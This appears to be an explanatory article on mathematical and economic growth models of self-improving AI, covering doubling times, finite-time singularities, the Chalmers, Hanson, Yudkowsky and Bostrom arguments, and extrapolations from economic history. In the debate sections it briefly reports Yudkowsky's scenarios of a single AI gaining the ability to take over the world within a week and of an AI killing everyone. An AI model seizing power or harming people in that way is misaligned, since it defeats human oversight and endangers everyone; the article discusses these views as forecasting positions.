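# Growth models of self-improving AI: how fast capability and economic output could rise

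## Growth rates, doubling times and what the models describe

Growth models of self-improving AI are equations that describe how fast AI systems get better when AI does part of the work of improving them. Some models cover only the AI systems, while others also describe how fast total economic output could rise. Estimates of how fast capability and output could grow once AI can do much of AI research differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who agree that AI would speed up its own improvement.

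The idea of an intelligence explosion predates the equations used to model it. In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. Each AI system builds a better one, which is also a more able AI researcher than its predecessor.

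Later writers named this process recursive self-improvement, but the phrase's meaning varies. Ord applies it even where people still do almost all of the work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "Intelligence explosion" has also changed in meaning. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, a far stronger condition than surpassing human intelligence.

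### Growth rate and doubling time

A growth rate is the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time. If an economy produces 100 units one year and 103 the next, it has grown by 3% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For growth that compounds continuously, the conversion is

doubling time = ln 2 / g

where g is the continuous growth rate and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. At 3% a year a quantity doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in 2.3 years, and at 300% in 0.23 years, or roughly twelve weeks.

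The difference between continuous and yearly growth rates matters when growth is fast. A quantity that grows 300% over a year has quadrupled, or doubled twice, so its doubling time is six months. At a continuous rate of 300% a year, the doubling time would be twelve weeks. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so something that triples every year has a continuous growth rate of ln 3, about 110% a year, and doubles about every seven and a half months. At 3% a year, the two readings give doubling times of about 23 years that differ by only a few months, so economists can usually ignore the distinction. Writers on AI mostly quote yearly multiples ("3x a year") and writers on the economy mostly quote yearly percentages, so comparing their figures takes some care. The usual threshold for explosive economic growth, world output rising by more than 30% a year, corresponds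 to a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

### Four shapes of growth

A high growth rate is a different thing from a rising one. To separate the cases, Ord starts from an equation common in economics, in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

Ȧ = k × A^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, Ȧ is its increase per unit of time, and k and p are constants. When p is 0, A gains the same amount every year, and growth is linear. When p is 1, the gain is proportional to A, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly gain, and growth is hyperbolic. The table gives an example of each, and of a double exponential, which needs a slightly different equation. All four curves start at 1 and at first grow by 10% a year.

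| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential (double exponential) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 30 | 4 | 20 | 194 million | no value |

In linear growth, the growth rate falls because the same yearly gain is a shrinking share of the total. Exponential growth has a constant rate, which here doubles the total every 6.9 years. Super-exponential growth is any growth whose proportional rate keeps rising, which includes hyperbolic growth. In the double-exponential column, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, from 10% a year at the start to 27% in year 10 and about 200% in year 30.

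The hyperbola has no value after year 10 because its infinitely many doublings take only 10 years in total. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. The doublings of the double exponential also get shorter (5.3 years, then 3.4, then 2.5), but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the curve never reaches a final date. Ord's general test is to add up the time the quantity spends at each level on the way to infinity and see whether the total is finite. The equation with a power of A cannot represent the intermediate case, in which the growth rate rises without a final date, because any p above 1 produces both. Ord objects that modellers who use this equation have treated two very different kinds of explosion as one.

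Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. In a growth model, the term means only that a quantity in the equation becomes infinite at a definite time, though futurists also use "singularity" for various turning points in the history of technology. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects any quantity to become infinite in a real AI system. Something outside the equation, such as a physical limit or a shortage of some input, would slow growth first, much as a population that grows exponentially eventually fills its habitat and levels off.

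The equation can still be useful before the date of the singularity. In the table, the hyperbola climbs from 10 to 100 in less than eleven months. If a real process followed it up to 100 and then flattened, the model would have correctly predicted a hundredfold rise and failed only in the last tenth of a year. Estimating how high the real curve goes before it bends requires evidence about limits, and the singularity's date has no bearing on it.

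### Efficiency, capability and output

Before anyone can put a growth rate on AI progress, they have to decide what is growing. The models track three quantities.

Software quality, usually written A, is an index of how good AI algorithms are. Developers train an AI system by running an algorithm over large amounts of data on specialised chips, and "compute" is the amount of calculation involved. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same result takes half the compute. They give the simple example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, which means A doubled about every nine months.

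Capability, meaning what AI systems can do, has no natural unit. One common stand-in is the time horizon used by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research group Epoch AI puts results from many tests on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the Epoch index, so each extra point multiplies their measure of capability by about 2.7. A different convention would give a different growth rate for the same AI systems. A claim that capability doubles every so many months therefore means little without a stated scale.

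Economic output is the value of what people and machines produce, which for a whole country is its gross domestic product (GDP). It is the easiest of the three to compare with the past, but the least directly connected to AI research.

Any of these can speed up while the others do not. Suppose software becomes ten times as efficient to run. Its owner can then run ten times as many copies of the same system on the same chips, which adds labour without making the system more intelligent. Ord observes that several recent models of an "intelligence explosion" describe this, and that "labour explosion" would be a better name. Capability can also rise with no change in the algorithms if developers train on more chips.

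The link between capability and output is even looser. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy would pay for. A computer can check automatically whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve quickly at such work but slowly at work whose results are hard to verify. If so, the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate for some time with little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Output can also rise without further gains in capability, as firms learn to use the systems they already have. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capability were to stop at its mid-2026 level.

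### Production functions and elasticities

The models relate these quantities using production functions, which give the amount of an output for any amounts of the inputs. For an AI laboratory, the output might be research progress, and the inputs might be research labour and the compute researchers use to run experiments.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is 0.5, then 1% more labour raises progress by 0.5%, and four times the labour doubles progress, provided the elasticity stays constant. When one effect leads to another, their elasticities multiply. If 1% better software raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then 1% better software raises research effort by 0.6%. Modellers measure the strength of a feedback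 loop by multiplying the elasticities around it.

Whether an elasticity stays constant depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose labour and compute initially matter equally in a laboratory, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while the compute stays the same. Under the standard production function with a constant σ, progress speeds up about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and slightly less than twofold if σ is 0.5.

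With σ at 0.5, the production function is 2 / (1/L + 1/K), where L is labour and K is compute, both equal to 1 at the start. Raising L to 100 while K stays at 1 gives 1.98, and no amount of further labour can raise the result above 2. The elasticity of progress with respect to labour falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Economists call this a bottleneck, because when σ is below 1 the scarcer input limits progress. At the start, a little extra labour would have had the same effect in all three laboratories, so data from a period of small changes can provide little evidence about the effect of a large one.

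### The tipping point and full automation

Two milestones recur in the literature, and discussions often treat them as one. Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every task in AI research and development at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cunningham and colleagues note that because this definition concerns only what AI can do, a laboratory might still employ people after the milestone is reached, due to regulation or slow adoption.

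After the tipping point, AI contributes enough to its own progress to keep that progress accelerating without growth in human labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, it requires that a 1% rise in software quality raise the yearly gain in software quality by more than 1%, counting all of its effects.

Full automation of AI research does not guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow. In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality doubles the effective number of AI researchers. But the easy improvements come first, so each doubling might take three times as much work as the one before. Because the work would triple while the workforce only doubled, each doubling would take 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress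 would slow despite full automation.

In another hypothetical laboratory, a fixed number of people keep some of the tasks. Each doubling of software quality raises total research effort by only 80%, but the next doubling takes 50% more work, so every doubling takes 1.5/1.8, or about 83%, of the time of the last one. This laboratory has passed the tipping point without full automation, but it may not stay past it. If the tasks that people keep are hard to replace, each doubling will add less to total effort than the one before, and the acceleration will fade. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of building AI systems far more than with others.

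AI progress could speed up without any help from AI, because the labour and compute used in research are growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the world's AI chips are growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories two- to threefold. An acceleration in the data is therefore not by itself a sign that AI research has passed the tipping point. In September 2026, they roughly calculated that the feedback was short of that point but strengthening.

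Full automation has not arrived either. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and over 90% by September, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). But Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured that summer, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

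## Why agreement on the outcome leaves the rate open

The best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion are verbal, and they are about where the process ends. People who accept the same argument can still disagree by decades or centuries about when it will get there.

### Chalmers's premises and their time words

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that opponents would have to name the one they reject. In his terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

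1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He supports the second by observing that engineers can usually improve a method that has just worked. The third premise is the same step that Good took in his argument.

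Chalmers cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He thought "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and noted that some people expect the last step to take days. A last step of three days and one of thirty years would both satisfy premise 3, though the first is more than 3,600 times as fast.

Chalmers's detailed proof of premise 3 leaves out the time words. It starts with the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator and defines δ as the difference in intelligence between them. If each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then by mathematical induction the series continues, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++. He acknowledges that this conclusion omits "soon after". To restore it, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so the later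 steps should take much less time than the step from humans to AI+, but this doesn't specify how long any step would take.

### Proportional gains without a clock

The crucial assumption in the proof, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the gains compound. A hundredfold rise then takes 49 generations, because 1.1 to the 49th power is about 107.

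The thesis fixes the number of generations but leaves open how long each one lasts. The same 49 steps can take less than a year or more than two centuries:

| Time per generation | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|
| One month at first, each 10% shorter than the last | 10 months |
| One week each | 11 months |
| One month each | 4 years |
| One month at first, each 10% longer than the last | 88 years |
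| Five years each | 245 years |

Nuclear fission also shows that the return per generation and the generation time are separate quantities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the first artificial reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the further breakdown of fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, had a multiplication factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction alone, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. If the factor had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky does not offer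 the reactor as evidence about AI.

One verbal argument does include a timescale. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. That total comes entirely from the assumptions. If the first doubling takes twenty years, the total is forty. If each doubling also needs twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two years and the total has no limit. Yudkowsky had published a version of this argument in 1996 and later marked it obsolete. His 2013 paper repeats the calculation with an 18-month doubling, which gives a total of 36 months, but he doesn't trust the number and treats it as a sign that research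 would go substantially faster.

The proportionality thesis might also be false. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, and gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but the total levels off about 21% above the starting point. He defends the thesis by observing that small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing comparable. This is weak support for a claim about a long chain of machines, because it compares two people at one moment in the history of science.

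In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries he was answering had focused on it. A teacher who heard him speak had parodied the argument by saying that a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may impose a limit. Anyone defending the original argument has to show that designing AI is different in these respects.

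Even if the thesis holds, the growth may be in something other than the abilities people care about. Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity H that depends on it. He requires only that a large enough increase in G always produce some increase in H. H could therefore be the base-10 logarithm of G. If G doubled every year, H would then gain about 0.3 points a year, which is linear growth. H would still eventually pass any given level, as the argument requires.

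### Hanson's objection and Chalmers's reply

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be interesting. Humanity's ability to do mental work has grown for as long as there have been humans, and for many tasks civilisation is as far beyond the humans of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. If this growth continues and speeds up again, as it did with farming and industry, Hanson expects superintelligence within a few centuries, so no special argument about machines that design machines is needed to reach that conclusion.

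Chalmers answered that Hanson ignores "the crucial temporal element". Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points over 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but not a gap close to the one between a human and a mouse. Cultural and economic growth may be more powerful, but by Hanson's account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gap of that size. Chalmers saw no argument that the same gain would take only centuries.

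This is a fair reply to an appeal to IQ scores, but it is less effective against the appeal to past accelerations, which was Hanson's reason for expecting the compression. It also relies on the least supported part of Chalmers's case. His conclusion allows superintelligence to take up to a few centuries, and without the time words it would be true even if superintelligence took 100,000 years. The formal proof does not favor either reading.

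*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's response to Hanson, quotes his forecast that the world economy may go through a transition lasting roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every 15 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take 150 years at the present pace but two and a half years at one doubling every three months. The economy would end up the same size either way, but several generations could adapt their laws and institutions over 150 years, whereas many legislatures would not complete a single term in two and a half.

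### Measured trends or underlying causes

Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on the same subject in *What Core Argument?* (2008). Yudkowsky then thought that a single AI might go from insignificance to being able to take over the world in about a week. Hanson guessed that this would require its capability to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings. Fitting these into a week would mean one doubling every 2.8 hours, while at the economy's present pace they would take 900 years. Hanson said that almost no AI researcher or growth economist would estimate such a fast rate, and that he found Yudkowsky's growth mathematics unpersuasive.

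In *Foom Debate, Again* ("foom" is slang for a sudden AI takeoff), Hanson later argued that better mathematics should come from economics. He thinks economists have the literature closest to the problem because they study how large systems increase their ability to achieve many different things. They have also tested their concepts against data. He counts only three events in the last few million years in which overall growth suddenly and lastingly sped up: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Dozens of other factors came and went without that effect. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and Hanson thinks it unlikely to speed up growth in the same way unless growth theory gives a particular reason to expect it.

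Hanson made a similar argument in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon worried about AI systems that are more capable than people and have different values. He replied that accelerating change of any kind creates such conflicts between generations, whether or not the descendants are machines. He listed acceleration among the long-run trends of history but gave no rate for it.

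Yudkowsky answered that the measured trends would not survive the change he and Hanson were trying to predict. He borrowed the point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists had data showing that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the US central bank tried to exploit the pattern, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern shifted. Yudkowsky thinks the steady doubling of computer speeds is the same kind of regularity, because it depended on engineers whose brains stayed the same. He asks the reader to imagine engineers who think a million times as fast as people and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to expect their next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half.

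He therefore proposed to model the causes, starting with what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. This is the amount of further improvement an AI gets by spending its abilities on better algorithms, faster computers or more of them. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle.** Each round of improvement returns only the logarithm of the work invested. With 1,000 units of work, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
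- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and doubling times fall to somewhere between a month and a year.
- **Explosion.** An AI gets large returns quickly from changes it can make at once, such as rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defended the third, but he found no single law in the historical evidence. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in rating. Intel's spending on research also grew exponentially, but the power of its chips doubled in less time than the spending did. He thought a good model should account for both facts. He also admitted that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions and that he lacked the data for numbers like Hanson's doubling times. He claimed that Hanson's estimates would be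 too low because they left out minds that are faster, larger or better designed. In response to a draft, Hanson wrote that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

The two also disagreed less about the eventual rate than the exchange might suggest. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson said that their key dispute was about how local the change would be when it started. He could accept a world economy that doubles every month, but he doubted that one small team could pull far ahead of everyone else, because innovations usually consist of many small improvements that spread between firms. He pointed to Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Its growth soon slowed, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that Lenat had since spent years giving a successor, Cyc, a great deal of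 knowledge, and it had not achieved rapid growth either. Self-improvement stalled in both programs, though neither came near human ability.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put time into the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and the AI system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom expected the effort to jump once the system did most of the work of improving itself. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

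The ratio can produce the same shapes of growth as Ord's equation. Suppose an AI system does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, linear if it rises in proportion to intelligence, and hyperbolic if it falls as intelligence rises.

The shape of the growth curve doesn't determine how fast growth is. In the exponential case, suppose that one unit of effort takes a year to add one unit of intelligence, and that the system supplies one unit of effort for each unit of intelligence it has. Intelligence then doubles every eight months. If the same gain takes twenty years, the doubling time is almost fourteen years. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low, but he gave no unit for measuring it and no estimate of its value, so we can't use the ratio to choose between these doubling times.

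His reasons are also open to doubt. One is that a project that reached human-level AI on very little hardware could cheaply buy much more and improve at once. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objects that developers would probably have used such an easy gain already, since buying hardware does not require a human-level AI. The record since then favours the objection, as developers have been expanding their stock of chips as fast as they can, well before AI research is fully automated.

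### Whether the growth assumption has support

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the verbal case does not justify its central assumption, that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate over a long period. He considers this a strong claim that needs equally strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect otherwise. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Large increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller improvements in performance. In his view, neither Chalmers's observations about human designers nor Bostrom's account of optimization power overcomes these doubts.

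This is hard to dispute as a judgement on the verbal arguments. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem. But Thorstad's reasons do not settle the rate either. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided research effort grows faster than the difficulty. In the models this is the condition r > 1, and whether it holds is an empirical question.

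The evidence from performance also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Likewise, returns that diminish on one scale can compound on another. Each doubling of computing power adds a constant amount to a chess rating, which looks like a poor return, but it also multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor, so the gains compound on a scale of odds. To predict a rate of self-improvement, we would need to know how much better each gain makes the system at AI research, which a chess rating does not show.

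### Making the claim testable

One solution is to replace words such as "fast" and "soon" with a statement about something people already measure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in 2018 when he defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in one year would qualify, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that one. To double in four years, output has to grow by about 19% a year on average, far above today's rate. A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be the fastest growth in history, and it would be visible in the statistics before the one-year doubling began. If growth went straight from 3% a year to a doubling every three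 months, there would be no such warning, and the forecast of a slow takeoff would be wrong.

Yudkowsky disagreed with the picture of fast takeoff that accompanied the definition, in which growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year. He expects growth to stay near its ordinary rate until an AI kills everyone, so output never doubles rapidly. His scenario is about what an AI can do, while Christiano's test uses economic output, which may lag far behind AI capability.

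The definition also leaves the final speed open. If world output started at 1 and followed a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 10, the takeoff would still count as slow. Output would double from 1.25 to 2.5 between years 2 and 6, and its first one-year doubling, from 5 to 10, would begin in year 8.

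## Growth rates inferred from economic history

Hanson extrapolates from economic history to forecast a world economy that doubles every few months or faster. He divides that history into eras of steady exponential growth. While people lived by foraging, their numbers doubled about every 100,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 100-fold with farming and a further 67-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between 8 and 12 weeks.

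### Eras of exponential growth

Hanson had worked out a more detailed version in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted combinations of a few exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. One model added four curves. Another combined three using a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which lets one era replace another either abruptly or gradually. He also counted the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier era.

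| Era | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foragers | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if a past jump repeats | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

In the three-curve version, each new era shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 144 to 246. Dividing the latest era's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate". But the precision depends on how he joined the curves. In the four-curve version, growth sped up in two smaller steps after the farming era, 15-fold and then 4-fold, and another 4-fold step would give a doubling time of four years. The two versions fit the data almost equally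 well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their estimates of the next doubling time differ by a factor of up to 160. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years.

Hanson also fitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and checked their predictions for the twentieth century, when output in his series rose 37-fold. The four-curve version predicted a 35-fold rise. The three-curve version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late. His dates for the next jump are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the version and on which past era he takes as a guide.

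Hanson suggests that growth could jump because a faster kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or some technology becomes cheap enough. The new kind can then spread inside the old economy for a long time before it noticeably affects total growth. In his example, an era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, say from 3% to 3.2%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause, but his estimate of the speed does not depend on any particular cause.

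### A single accelerating curve

Other researchers have fitted the same history with one smooth curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation for world population in *Science*. They assumed that a larger population grows faster because people who communicate can cooperate against nature. Their fit to about two thousand years of estimates was

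N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the population and T is the number of years left until late 2026. This is almost exactly the hyperbola with p = 2 in Ord's equation, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population researcher Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had an error margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social or ecological limits to intervene. The equation gives a population of 179 billion for November 2025, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

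The equation did well for its first three decades, though. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections became inaccurate only around 1993. But world population growth had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Population stayed close to an accelerating curve for 25 years after the growth rate had peaked, so a good fit to a total is weak evidence that growth is still speeding up.

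The economist Michael Kremer supplied an economic mechanism in 1993: more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. In its simplest form, everyone has the same chance of a useful idea and anyone can use it, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Output is technology times P^α, where P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. If incomes stay at subsistence, because every gain in output feeds more people, population has to grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Its growth rate is therefore also proportional to population:

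Ṗ / P = c × P

where c is a constant. Twice as many people means twice the growth rate, which again gives a hyperbola with p = 2. Kremer tested the relationship on estimates that went back a million years and ended in 1960. He found that a doubling of population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3, as Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports.

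David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output and added chance. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s and B are constants, and δ allows for depreciation. The shocks represent events such as the Black Death, and each one changes the whole later path because growth depends on the level of output already reached. From data for 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date of the singularity is 2047, and the 95% range is 16 years either way. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives an even chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

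The 16-year margin assumes that the equation is right. Other data and other fits give a much wider spread of dates:

| Data | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| World output over two million years (Hanson's best hyperbola) | 2004 |
| World output to 2000, De Long's estimates (Roodman) | 2022 |
| World population to the 1950s (von Foerster and colleagues) | 2026 |
| World output to 2000, Roodman's estimates (Roodman) | 2031 |
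| World output to 2019, preferred fit (Roodman) | 2047 |
| World output over a million years to 2019, with yearly data after 1950 (Roodman) | 2060 |
| World population to 2019 (Roodman) | 2175 |

Three of these dates have passed. Adding data for 2000 to 2019 delayed Roodman's own date by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. When he extended a related model to include a natural resource that production depletes, accelerating growth exhausted the resource and output fell to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

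### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's mechanism works only if extra output leads to extra people. This stopped happening in the demographic transition, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change to about 1880. Machines and technology continued to accumulate, but the workforce no longer grew along with output, so the returns to them were too low for growth to keep accelerating. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year. Davidson explains the steady rate as a balance between a growing number of researchers and ideas that get harder to find.

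The worldwide birth rate fell later, from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s. This delay is why von Foerster's equation could hold for so long after the demographic transition began in rich countries.

One change in family size therefore explains both the long acceleration and its end, which strongly favours the theory. The steady growth that followed is harder to explain. Roodman points out that American income per person has grown at a fairly constant 1.7% a year since 1820, well before the supposed break. Population growth is the most natural source of steady economic growth, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He thinks the steady period could still be a century-long departure from accelerating growth, or the start of a lasting slowdown.

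AI could restore the broken link if it substitutes very effectively for human labour in both production and research. Extra output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Davidson argues that we should expect this loop to accelerate growth by default, since the earlier one did. A month before von Foerster's date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth had come back "as a hypothesis about software".

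Even if Davidson is right, the new loop may not run at the same speed as the old one. The constant c in Kremer's equation depends on how often a person has a useful idea and how many more people each idea can support. AI systems differ from people in both respects, and a company can copy one immediately, whereas a person takes about two decades to grow up. A rate fitted to twelve thousand years of human population growth therefore cannot be applied to AI systems.

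### Few eras and poor data

Hanson's forecast relies on two jumps in human history, or three if animal brains count. The doubling time for foragers also depends on very rough figures. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that multiplying the original source's population density by its inhabited area gives 9.65 million people. When contacted by Roodman, the source's author readily assumed there was a mistake.

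Later figures are uncertain too. A standard database gives the margin of error for world population as 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700. Roodman had to infer most incomes before 1500 from population, so his early output figures mostly reflect population. When he shifted all of his figures down or up by margins of this size, the projected singularity moved only to 2050 or 2043. Errors of this kind probably did not create the long acceleration.

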